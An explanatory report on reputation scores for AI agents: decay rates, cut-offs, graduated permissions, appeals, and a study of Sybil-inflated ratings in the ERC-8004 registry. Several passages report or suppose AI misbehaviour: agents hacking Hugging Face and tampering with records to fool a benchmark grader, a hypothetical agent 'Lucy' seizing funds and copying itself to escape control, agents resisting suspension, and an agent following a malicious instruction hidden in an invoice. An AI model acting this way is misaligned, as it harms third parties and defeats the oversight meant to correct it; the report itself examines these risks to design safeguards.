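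A record that never fades can weaken incentives in another way. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies a long-lived seller who deals with a succession of one-time buyers. Buyers think the seller may be committed to always behaving in a certain way, such as working hard, but it is actually an ordinary seller that would cut corners if it had only one sale to make. Buyers see every past result, but the results are noisy, so honest work can still lead to a bad one.

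In every equilibrium, buyers eventually learn that the seller is the ordinary type. When the record is long, one more bad result hardly affects what buyers believe, so the seller can cut corners and lose almost nothing. Many small lapses eventually reveal its type, and it loses its reputation. This result concerns the long run, and Cripps and colleagues accept an earlier finding that a patient seller can at first earn nearly as much as if it were committed.

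The size of the two effects depends on the half-life. The table below assumes an agent with one report a day, a success rate that makes it worth up to $10 a week, and customers who pay a new name in proportion to how much evidence it has relative to the old name. It uses the Beta mean and the same weekly discount factor of 0.99. The first two result columns show how much lower the score is after a bad report than after a good one, first on the day of the report and then summed over all later days.

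| Half-life | Drop on the day | Drop added up over time | Cost of a new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.15 | 0.71 | $7 |
| 90 days | 0.008 | 0.83 | $157 |
| No decay, ten-year record | 0.0003 | 0.16 | about $850 |

With no decay, an established agent loses little from a lapse, which matches the reasoning of Cripps and colleagues. With a three-day half-life, a bad report has a large but brief effect. Its total effect is slightly smaller than with a ninety-day half-life, and an agent loses almost nothing by taking a new name. On these assumptions, a half-life of months disciplines agents better than one of days. Faster decay would work better if the operator were very impatient, or if customers rejected any agent whose score dipped below a fixed level.

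Two of Cripps and colleagues' assumptions fit agents well. Reports about agents are noisy, and a public log can preserve the whole history. But the theorem also requires that the seller's type never change, whereas an operator can replace an agent's model at any time. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need a source of renewed uncertainty like this, so frequent model changes may keep customers alert even without decay. The theorem also doesn't apply where customers detect every lapse with certainty, as they might when an agent only has to return a deposit on time.

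Other economists have preserved sellers' incentives by showing buyers less information. Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, considered a central service that sees every past result but publishes only one of a limited number of ratings. If there is some initial chance that the seller is committed, the service can design the ratings so that a good reputation remains valuable to the seller after any history. This holds in at least one equilibrium, though a real market might not settle there. Hiding information doesn't help if there is no initial chance that the seller is committed.

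Ekmekci's method requires that buyers can't see past results. This conflicts with much of the design of open agent networks, which let anyone recompute a score from the full record.

In *Limited Records and Reputation*, Liu and Skrzypacz model buyers who see only a seller's last few actions. This limit greatly changes the seller's behaviour but doesn't produce steady honesty. Trust in an opportunistic seller can grow gradually even when current buyers know it is opportunistic, because they benefit while it rebuilds its record. The harm falls on later buyers, who can't see the earlier cheating. An agent whose record decays quickly could follow the same cycle of good conduct and cheating without changing its name.

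The model in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2024) is closer to a fading score, because buyers see only how often the seller took each action in a recent period, not the order. For a certain class of payoffs, buyers do nearly as well as possible in every equilibrium only if that period is shorter than some cutoff. But these buyers see the seller's true actions, while witnesses are often wrong about what an agent did.

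Most of this theory assumes that a seller has a single permanent name. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) allows for both noisy results and free name changes. In its model, buyers see roughly how many of a seller's latest *N* ratings were negative. Showing one rating can be as effective as showing hundreds when names are permanent. If sellers can change names freely, the market must start every newcomer with the worst possible record to prevent resets. Showing only the latest rating, which leaves a newcomer with just one bad mark to clear, is then strictly better than showing more.

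This result supports short records even where agents can change names freely, but it relies on Dellarocas's assumption that everyone already knows each seller's ability, so ratings only have to discourage cheating. That assumption rarely holds for AI agents. A customer choosing an invoice-checking agent also wants to know whether it succeeds 90 or 60 per cent of the time, and one rating can't show that.

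The half-life that best predicts the next report may give operators weaker incentives than another half-life would. In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2015) studied how a rating should combine old and new evidence to make the rated party work harder. In their model, the best rating depends on the rated party's preferences as well as on the evidence.

Keeping evidence of theft for longer than evidence of ordinary mistakes would discourage theft by agents that want to keep their names. It wouldn't stop an operator from abandoning a name, because a new one has no record of the theft. A service can prevent this only by making new names hard to get or attaching the record to the operator.

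## Using scores to choose agents and set their permissions

Suppose Birch, Elm and Fir all offer to check the furniture importer's invoices. Under Cairn's formula, Birch scores 0.85, Elm scores 0.60 from two perfect reports, and Fir scores 0.17 from two good reports and twenty bad ones.

The importer could set a cut-off, for instance 0.5, and reject Fir. It could assign jobs at random in proportion to the agents' scores, which gives Birch 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.60 + 0.17), or about 52 per cent of the jobs, Elm 37 per cent and Fir 10 per cent. Or it could use the scores to set how much each agent may do, so that Birch sees more data than Elm and works with less supervision.

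The rule for choosing agents affects both how many bad jobs the importer gets and which agents get new reports. The cut-off looks safest for avoiding bad jobs. Fir does only about one job in eleven well, so under proportional choice Fir alone would do nine or ten of every hundred jobs badly.

### What a cut-off does to the evidence

Chard and colleagues compared these rules in their simulation of Cairn, in which some agents always answered wrongly. They measured how well the scores identified these liars using F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged agents that really are liars) with recall (the share of liars that the scores flag):

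F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last column of the table converts each result into the share of liars caught, assuming that the scores flag no honest agent.

| How customers choose | F1 | Liars caught |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 | 100% |
| In proportion to score | 0.94 | 89% |
| Only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 | 4% |

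Choosing agents at random or in proportion to their scores keeps sending some work to agents with low scores, and each failure produces another bad report. With a cut-off score, a liar fails once or twice, drops below the cut-off and gets no more work. Its few bad reports then fade until it looks like an agent that nobody has tried.

The cut-off directed work away from the liars, but the 0.07 means that the record no longer shows who they are. That matters to any customer who reads the record with a lower cut-off.

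The cut-off also matters to honest agents with an unlucky start. In Cairn, the score of an agent with more bad evidence than good rises towards 0.5 as the reports about it fade, but never reaches it. With a cut-off of exactly 0.5, two or three false complaints could therefore exclude an honest agent permanently, since it would get no work with which to disprove them. With a cut-off of 0.4, Fir would qualify again just by waiting. The minimum confidence also excludes newcomers, since their confidence starts at zero.

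Choosing agents in proportion to their scores creates its own cycle. Cairn's scoring caught nearly all the agents that turned bad after a good start. Those agents then got little work, so their bad reports faded and customers began to choose them again. They failed and were caught again, and each round left some customer with a bad job.

A service could reduce that cost by keeping the cut-off for real work and sending rejected agents an occasional test job with a known answer. One failed test every three days would hold an agent's Cairn score between 0.40 and 0.46, while an agent that had improved could raise its score above the cut-off again. The tests would have to be indistinguishable from real jobs.

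### Warnings that a search doesn't find

Customers without a list of candidates may start with a search. Cairn's search compares a description of the task with the reasons witnesses gave for their ratings. Chard and colleagues tested it on Cairn's live log, which held 933 reports about 218 tools and data sources. They used 894 past tasks as queries, left out the text of each agent's own report, and checked whether the search found the tool the agent had used. That tool came first for 36 per cent of queries and appeared in the top five for 65 per cent.

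When the right tool had mostly bad reports, it appeared in the top five only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for other tools. Chard and colleagues explain that descriptions of failures resemble the task description less closely than descriptions of successes do.

This does little harm to a customer who picks from the list, but it could mislead one who searches to see whether anyone has had trouble with a particular tool. Chard and colleagues warn that a tool's absence from the results is not evidence that it is safe. Looking the tool up by name is more reliable because Cairn then always returns its score.

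### Permissions that widen with the record

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes "graduated authority". Low-trust agents would face a cap on the value of each transaction and mandatory oversight, while agents with good reputations would work with minimal intervention. The paper gives no figures. The importer might let Elm read one month's invoices and report its findings to a person, and let Birch read the whole year's and cancel duplicate payments of up to $500.

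Under the paper's proposal, even an agent with a high score would get standing permissions only for routine, reversible work. In areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, it would get access for one task at a time, sometimes only after a person approved it. An excellent record offers limited protection because the agent can still read a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice and misuse its valid access.

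An agent that hires another should pass on only part of its access. If Birch is allowed to read the whole invoice database and hires Elm to check the March invoices, Elm should get read-only access to the March rows. The paper adds that Birch may be good at checking invoices but poor at judging other agents, in which case an outside verifier should approve the transfer of access.

The paper also describes a rule it calls a circuit breaker, which would automatically cancel an agent's access, and any access it had passed on, as soon as its score fell suddenly. The shorter an agent's record, the fewer bad reports it would take to trip the breaker. If the breaker trips when a Cairn score falls by 0.05, an agent with five perfect reports would lose its access after one completely bad report, whereas Birch, with forty reports, would lose it after three. An attacker could therefore stop Birch in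 the middle of a job by filing three false complaints. The breaker also needs live scores rather than saved ones.

Suspending an agent may also change its incentives. In an abstract carried by Legal Theory Blog (*Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents*, 2026), Wulf Kaal, a law professor at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, argues that an agent with a record to lose may do better by accepting a temporary pause than by resisting it, provided that it keeps the record and enough of its goals can be delayed. The prospect of an indefinite pause weakens this incentive and can reverse it. Fast decay could have a similar effect, because a two-week suspension might leave little of the record. A service could avoid this by pausing decay during a suspension.

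Graduated authority has another drawback, similar to that of the cut-off. Customers save money by checking trusted agents less, so the agents with the most access have their work checked the least. Suppose Birch's operator switches to a model that gets half its jobs wrong. A customer who inspects every job will find a bad one after two jobs on average, while one who inspects a random twentieth of the jobs will take forty.

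Some limits should therefore stay in place whatever the score. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person concerned, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These also protect against an agent that has no record or that an attacker has hijacked.

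### When agents stop checking each other

If the customer is an AI agent, the model it runs on may affect how much it reduces its checking. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a game in which four agents try to escape from a room. The agents had no trust scores and judged their teammates from a running summary of earlier games.

Each agent knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team needs all four answers for the password. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer to each puzzle, but not the answer itself. In every round it has three options.

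- It can pass.
- It can pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently.
- It can volunteer a password. A correct one frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one eliminates the volunteer.

If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Survivors of a successful escape keep their remaining coins.

Three of the agents, A, B and C, ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that made it right or wrong on a fixed schedule. The others could only infer D's mistakes from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's elimination. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that kept no memory between games, and treated a fall in paid checks as a sign of trust.

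The table shows checks per game, counting only games in which D was right. In the "early failure" columns, D was wrong in the first of eleven games and right in the other ten.

| Model | Checks without memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, early failure | Share of checks on D, without memory | Share on D, early failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
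| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

When D was always right, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini made a smaller cut, and the paper is inconsistent about whether chance could explain that cut.

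After one early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed many more of their checks at D. Chen describes the two Claude models as re-checking the whole team instead. That fits Opus, but Sonnet checked no more often after the early failure than when D had never failed. Both Claude models checked more when D failed in the fourth and fifth games, after three good ones. Opus went from 1.3 checks to 2.5 and Sonnet from 2.2 to 2.9.

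Models came to trust a partner with a clean record within a few games, but they were slower to regain trust in one that had failed. By the end, most had not returned to their lowest level of checking.

The timing of failures also affected how often the agents checked D. When D failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its later checks at D, compared with 24 per cent when D failed in the first and fifth. For Opus the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. Chen suggests that after two failures in a row, the agents form a simple story, that D is unreliable, and carry it from game to game.

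A Beta trust score that keeps 90 per cent of its old evidence after each game would end at 0.80 after the adjacent failures and 0.79 after the separated ones, because one of the separated failures is more recent. The models' reaction could be unfair in practice, since a single server outage can cause several failures in a row, but in this experiment it mainly harmed D's standing. The four more capable models finished with almost the same number of coins in both cases, differing by at most 0.06 per game.

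Checking less was associated with better results overall. GPT-5.1 earned the most coins under every schedule and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest. In the games with scripted failures, Flash's agents survived 44 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1, and 99 per cent of Flash's eliminations happened because nobody volunteered. But no single policy suited every condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched GPT-5.1 when D was always right, but fell behind both Claude models when D failed twice in the first two games.

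Chen concludes that compulsory maximum checking is not a safety policy. The game's rules favour that conclusion because an agent dies in every round without a volunteer, whereas the importer could wait another day for its invoices with little harm. The experiment was also small, with five runs per model when D was reliable and ten for each schedule of failures, and its puzzles were simple arithmetic.

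GPT-5.1 made only 15 per cent as many checks with a reliable partner as it did without memory. If customers reduce their checking this much but keep filing reports, most of their favourable reports about a trusted agent will be about work they never examined.

### Who may see a score

A score that controls an agent's access to work affects the agent's operator, its customers and the witnesses, who have different reasons to want the evidence public or private. Cairn lets anyone read its ratings. AI Frontiers, a publication on AI policy, argues that agent identifiers, a related case, should generally collect limited data under clear rules about who may use it and for what.

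In *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, Li and Xia (2026) propose giving each audience its own view of a record. Each view would state its purpose, omissions, redactions and expiry date. A customer considering Birch might see the score and the kinds of job behind it, while an auditor could read the full reports. Li and Xia caution that a view can match the record perfectly even when the record is incomplete.

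Birch's operator would need to see any complaint that lowers Birch's score in order to answer it. But eBay sellers retaliated against buyers who complained, and agents' operators might do the same. Hiding the customer's name wouldn't help much if the complaint describes a job that only one customer ordered.

### Contesting a report

Li and Xia's design also includes a formal way to challenge records of individual actions, which a scoring service could extend to the reports behind a score. Suppose a travel company hires Birch to check its April invoices, then gives it 0 for missing duplicates in May. In a challenge, Birch's operator would identify the report, state the grounds, attach the signed job description, ask the service to exclude the report and set a deadline for a response. A later record would give the decision, who made it, when it takes effect and any route of appeal. The service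 would keep both records beside the original report so readers could follow the dispute.

The service must decide how to treat the report while the dispute is open. Counting it in full rewards false complaints, but leaving it out encourages operators to challenge every negative report. The service could publish both scores, which for Birch would be 0.84 with the report and 0.85 without it.

Appeals also have to be quick if evidence fades quickly. With a three-day half-life, a successful appeal after two weeks barely changes Birch's score because the false report has almost faded, and Birch may already have lost work or access. With a ninety-day half-life, the report would still have 90 per cent of its weight after two weeks, so correcting it would still be worthwhile.

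Mistakes also weaken deterrence, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog. Suppose an agent's record is worth $1,000, misconduct destroys it 80 per cent of the time, and mistakes destroy an honest agent's record 20 per cent of the time. Misconduct then adds 60 percentage points to the risk of losing the record, so the expected penalty is $600. If appeals cut the rate of mistaken losses to 5 per cent, the expected penalty rises to $750.

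Li and Xia have specified the records but haven't built the system, and they don't claim records can settle every dispute. In one of their examples, a customer's log shows that its software blocked an action, while the provider's log shows that the action took effect. Software can check the signatures, times and sequence of events, but if the contradiction remains, an adjudicator with recognised authority has to decide. Li and Xia leave the legal consequences to contracts, applicable law or the adjudicator.

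### Who answers for a wrong score

Responsibility for a wrong score depends on what caused the error. The travel company would be the obvious party to answer for a false report, and the scoring service for a faulty calculation or an ignored challenge. Sometimes the fault lies with the person who instructed the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out that carrying out a malicious instruction may unfairly damage a reliable agent's reputation, and asks auditors to distinguish such cases from the agent's own failures.

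An operator may find it hard to enforce any of this. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, expects several registries of agents, run by companies such as Experian and the card networks. It worries less about their accuracy and security than about what an operator can do when a registry downgrades its agent, asking "what is your recourse, and in whose courtroom?" The firm argues that agents can be accountable without a central bureau and favours credentials that others can verify.

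In TrustChain, which has no bureau, each participant calculates its own scores, so no company can correct a score for everyone. Birch's operator would have to convince each customer separately, including customers it has never heard of. A bureau has more power to harm an operator, but it can also give the operator one place to appeal and one company to sue. A bureau therefore seems a better starting point for businesses that depend on their scores, provided that its contract names a court or arbitrator the bureau doesn't control.

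### A credit system for agents without owners

Most of these remedies assume that a person or company is responsible for the agent. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (November 2026), Lopez called for an AI credit system to deal with agents that have no owner. Lopez founded the AI Rights Institute, which works on legal and economic frameworks for AI accountability.

The case in the title is the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November. About 700 of the company's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to beat a benchmark. They had also tried to tamper with their own records to fool the automated grader. California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. A bill that two US senators announced in October would likewise make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems.

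Lopez then imagines an agent called Lucy, which moves money into a wallet that only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Nobody has documented such an agent, but Lopez sees no technical obstacle to one. Lopez doubts that anyone can settle whether Lucy is conscious, or that we can rely on preventing agents like it from appearing.

AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* bases the credit analogy on how reputation affects whether people can find work, buy insurance and borrow money. The institute wants reputation and legal liability to constrain self-governing AI systems in the same way. The idea has some force because Lucy must pay for its server. If it needs income to do so, customers and hosting companies could refuse to deal with it until it had a decent record.

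But an agent that already has enough money doesn't need customers, and one that steals doesn't need a good reputation, so the system would have the least influence over the agents that Lopez worries about most. The newsletter Digital Bytes makes a related objection to the credit files that agents already have on blockchains. These files come with escrow and arbitration, but there is still no one to sue, because no jurisdiction treats an AI agent as a legal person. Liability would require either a human owner, which Lucy lacks, or a new legal status for Lucy.

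Copying causes another difficulty. AI Frontiers notes that operators can fork, clone or merge agents, and that an agent may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. If Lucy makes ten copies and all inherit its record, one can cheat while the other nine keep benefiting from the old score. Lowering all ten scores when one copy steals would give the copies a reason to restrain one another, but only if the bureau can tell which agents are copies.

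Drucker Forum's *Reputation Is a Living Record of Trust* objects to a single score that agents might use to judge companies, calling it "a category error". It predicts that businesses would start gaming a universal score within a quarter, and compares a score run by a platform's owner to a social credit system. It recommends instead giving agents evidence to weigh for each decision. Separate scores for separate kinds of work would partly answer this objection, though an operator could still game each of them.

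Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that it would be unjustified and disastrous to grant frontier AI systems personhood, the legal status an ownerless agent would need. They recommend, among other measures, registration and control by natural persons. Under such rules, companies could refuse to deal with Lucy because it has no owner, however good its record. No one would then have to decide what a machine owes its creditors. The rules would still depend on server companies and payment services turning away unregistered agents, just as Lopez's credit system would depend on them turning away agents with bad scores.

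## What a public registry of agent ratings has recorded

Most evidence so far about scoring agents comes from designs and simulations. ERC-8004, the standard for agents on blockchains, has been running since January 2026 and provides records from a live system, where almost anyone can rate an agent for less than a cent.

Developers at MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the ERC-8004 standard in August 2025, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy. The standard defines three registries.

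- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number, in the form of a transferable token, and a link to a file describing its services.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings.
- The Validation Registry is meant to store the results of independent checks, scored from 0 to 100. A validator might re-run a job with its own deposit at stake, or check a proof from secure hardware that a particular program did the work.

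In this system a report is a rating, and the account that files it is a reviewer. A rating contains a number, up to two tags for what the number measures, and optional links to the service used and to a longer file. Any account may rate an agent except the agent's owner and authorised operators. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains that the registry takes the reviewer's address from the transaction, so nobody can file a rating in another account's name without that account's key. A reviewer can revoke a rating, but it stays visible.

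One early rating, in QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026), dates from the day after the launch. It gives an agent a score of 84 and includes a comment that its feedback was "actually helpful". It has no tags or mention of a job or payment.

In the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task also authorised the customer to rate it. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept that rule and limited ratings to between 0 and 100. The version now running has neither restriction. Without the authorisation rule, an agent that performs badly can't stop its customers from rating it, but people who have never hired an agent can rate it too.

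The registry offers a function that averages the ratings from whichever reviewers and tags the user selects, but it keeps no official score. Singh reports that participants in the early discussion feared a single official number would invite gaming and monopoly. The function gives old ratings the same weight as new ones, so anyone who wants old ratings to fade must apply a half-life themselves.

### The first hundred days

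*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xiong, Li and colleagues, examines every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

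Most of the 173,473 registrations were not working agents. On Ethereum, 53 per cent had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid file, but most of the descriptions came from a single template for a trading agent. Reserving a name for later use is legitimate, so these figures aren't evidence of wrongdoing, but the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are available for work.

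Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an agent's average rating must meet before a customer can rely on it. The ratings must share a scale, a few hostile reviewers must not control the average, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulating the ratings must cost more than it gains.

### Ratings on different scales

The registry accepts almost any number. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* lists examples from the standard in which a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560 both go into the registry as 560. An agent with a quality rating of 90, a 1 for being reachable and a revenue entry of 1,600 has a plain average of about 564, which doesn't measure anything.

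Selecting a single tag helps only partly, because reviewers use the same tag in different ways. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, apparently because some reviewers rated out of 5 and others out of 100. Some tags carry no information because every rating is the same. On Base, all 957 ratings tagged "miner-vouch" were 1, and all 2,946 tagged "trade" were 0.

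Xiong and colleagues also compared the average ratings of agents rated on two blockchains. For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two averages was 0.05, close to zero. For 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base, it was 0.14, which could be due to chance. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly all 159 agents averaged between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which left little variation to compare.

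### How many ratings it takes to move a score

Because a rating can be enormous or negative, one is enough to give an agent any average. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, a reviewer can move the mean to a target τ with a single rating of

(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to 0.

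Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still file several. With *k* ratings of 100, the new mean is (*nm* + 100*k*) / (*n* + *k*). Setting that equal to τ gives

*k* = *n*(τ − *m*) / (100 − τ)

An agent with ten ratings averaging 85 therefore needs 10 × 5 / 10 = 5 more ratings of 100 to reach 90. The new mean is (850 + 500) / 15 = 90.

Lowering a good agent's average takes fewer ratings. If an agent has ten ratings averaging 95, a single rating of 0 lowers its average to 86. If it has a hundred ratings with the same average, an attacker needs six zeros to bring it below 90.

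Few agents in the registry have close to a hundred ratings. The average was two per rated agent on Ethereum, about four on Base and about seven on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues used 90 as the threshold for a trusted agent and found that the median agent could cross it with one rating of 100.

### Ratings without evidence of a job

A reviewer can attach a proof of payment or a reference to a particular task, but the registry doesn't require or check either. Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings, depending on the blockchain, had neither.

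Reviewers may have hired an agent without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues looked for signs that reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone. They searched for signed transfers of the digital dollar USDC, the form x402 payments take. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent one, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings.

The test counts a payment to any recipient, even one the reviewer never rated, because the researchers couldn't reliably match payments to agents. Several agents may share a wallet, and some payments pass through a common escrow account. This makes the test lenient, but it also misses reviewers who used a free service or paid by ordinary transfer. It shows that most of these ratings lack support in payment records, but it doesn't show that the reviewers never used the agents.

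### Cheap attacks and small prizes

The median fee for filing one rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. One rating is enough to move the median agent's score across the threshold, so these are also the median costs of doing so. The five ratings in the earlier example would cost about 1.4 cents on Base.

To estimate what an attacker could gain, Xiong and colleagues added up the payments each agent on Base had received. Among agents with at least one payment that the researchers could attribute, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of an attack, and the mean was $16.74.

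An agent's past income may overstate the profit from a better score, because a fake rating might bring in no customers and even an honest agent keeps only part of what it earns. But at a cost of a quarter of a cent, the attack could be profitable even if it rarely worked. The median of $0.70 suggests that little money depended on these scores in the spring of 2026, so the records may not show how attackers would behave if the sums were larger.

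### Tracing who funded the reviewers

A new wallet usually needs some currency to pay its first transaction fee, and the blockchain permanently records who sent it. Xiong and colleagues used these records to look for Sybil attacks. They linked reviewers whose first funds came from the same account, and linked each reviewer to any other reviewer it had funded. They followed these links across all three blockchains and flagged the resulting groups. They ignored funding from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, because many unrelated people may use the same contract.

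| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with a flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no rating after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

After removal, only about 6,000 of the 34,461 rated agents still had a rating. A second table in the paper gives slightly different figures, such as 89.4 per cent instead of 86.8 for the last entry, but shows the same pattern.

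If an agent still had some ratings after the flagged ones were removed, its score could rise or fall. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 7 or 11 points, depending on which of the two tables is right. On BNB Smart Chain, they had lowered it by 9 or 10 points. For Base, the tables differ too much to be useful, with a reduction of 0.2 points in one and 9 in the other.

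Some groups of reviewers gave ratings that are hard to explain as independent opinion. One account on Ethereum funded nine reviewers, who filed 90 ratings of just three agents, and 89 per cent of those ratings were 100. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder filed 21,863 ratings, mostly of exactly 70. On Base, 80 wallets each gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of them have had no activity since.

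### What a shared funder can and can't prove

In these cases, the reviewers' behaviour and their funding together make coordination very likely. A shared funder alone is weaker evidence, because cryptocurrency exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts, so thousands of strangers may have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues exclude contracts but don't mention excluding exchange accounts. A company that gives new users their first few cents of currency would also look like one person with many wallets. If the groups include many such users, the flagged shares are too high.

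The method also misses some attackers. The 80 wallets on Base got their money through a contract, so the funding rule wouldn't link them to one another. The researchers found that group by tracing who had operated the contract. An attacker could also evade the rule by funding each wallet from a different source.

On Base, 713 of the 770 ratings that came with a payment proof were flagged, the same 92.6 per cent as for ratings without one. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof means nothing, because a reviewer can write anything in that field. But they also found that 669 of the ratings on Base carried a payment code, and they traced 668 of those codes to real payments through a shared escrow account for agents' jobs. The paper doesn't establish whether the reviewers paid to make false ratings look genuine, copied other people's codes, or were real customers of a platform that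 funds its users' wallets and were flagged by mistake.

One person's control of a group of reviewers doesn't prove that the rated agent's owner hired them. On Base, at least 94 per cent of rated agents in every quality category had flagged ratings, including agents with no file and so no obvious way to attract customers. Many owners probably never knew about these ratings. RNWY, a service that displays such warnings, cautions that a flagged agent "may be the beneficiary, the victim, or uninvolved". Zhang and colleagues also describe the groups only as "candidate coordinated campaigns".

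Shared funding therefore seems better suited to limiting a group's influence than to accusing anyone of fraud. If fifty wallets have one funder, a service can count them as one witness until it learns more. That would be unfair to fifty strangers who use the same exchange, but would harm them less than deleting their reports.

### The designers' reply

The standard's designers never presented the plain average as a measure of trust. When they wrote the first draft, they already expected other services to calculate scores. The draft on Ethereum's site warns that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, and says its contribution is "to make signals public and use the same schema". In the deployed version, anyone who asks for an average must list the reviewers to include. On this view, Xiong and colleagues have tested the raw material for a trust score as if it were the score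 itself.

Xiong and colleagues acknowledge these intentions, and they revised the paper after showing their findings to the proposers. They answer that customers don't yet have an established source of information for choosing trustworthy reviewers, and that a separate scoring service has to work with the same unsupported ratings.

The reply is a fair defence of the design, but it doesn't protect people who use the average anyway. At least one later standard, HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal)*, collects an agent's average ERC-8004 rating and number of ratings as a signal.

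Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard:

- Give each tag a unit, a range and a direction (whether higher is better), and define one standard tag for an overall rating.
- Replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which ignores extreme values, and limit each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require each rating to refer to a settled payment or a checked task, or at least show how many ratings do.
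- Make influence more expensive as the money at stake grows, through deposits or by giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more.
- Supply a default Sybil filter with a limit for each funder.
- Adopt one standard test of whether an agent is active, and hide agents that fail it from searches.

The changes that raise the cost of an attack seem the most important. Suppose ten reviewers have each given an agent 85. Five ratings of 100 would raise the mean to 90 but leave the median at 85, and an attacker would need ten to raise the median. Using the median would therefore raise the cost of an attack on Base from 1.4 cents to 2.7. Requiring a payment would help more, although owners could still pay their own agents. None of the recommendations deals with the age of ratings.

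### Newer counts, and why they disagree

The registry has grown since May. Singh wrote in September that the Identity and Reputation registries were running on more than twenty networks. The Validation Registry, which is intended for high-stakes work, still had no official public record. It was not part of the official release because its developers had withdrawn it to rework it with specialists in secure hardware. Projects that need independent checks have to arrange them with particular providers.

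Estimates of the number of registered agents vary widely. Zhang and colleagues cite more than 550,000 by October. At the end of November, the commercial tracker Aspern showed 2,358,039 registrations and 911,582 ratings. Part of the gap may come from the number of networks each source covers.

Aspern also reports that 92 per cent of rated agents have only one reviewer, and that ten addresses wrote 34 per cent of all ratings. It doesn't explain its counting method or name the ten addresses alongside these figures, so both figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The first figure is plausible, because Pfand8004's *Reputation is a graph property, not a number you type*, from a separate scoring service, reports a similar share, 89 per cent of the 34,563 agents it has indexed.

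TrustAgent's *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* (2026) is easier to check, because TrustAgent published its program and raw results. TrustAgent sells scores based on the registry, so it has an interest in showing that the raw ratings are bad. On 28 July it counted 374,082 ratings on Base. 62 addresses had submitted 75.1 per cent of them, all for a single agent, and a day later the same addresses had added another 3,309. Of the 11,040 reviewers, 89.6 per cent had rated only one agent.

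TrustAgent also ran its own Sybil filter on the ratings of 150 randomly chosen agents and flagged 8.8 per cent, compared with 92.6 per cent in the study by Xiong and colleagues. TrustAgent attributes the gap to the difference between counting agents and counting ratings, since one heavily rated agent dominates any count of ratings.

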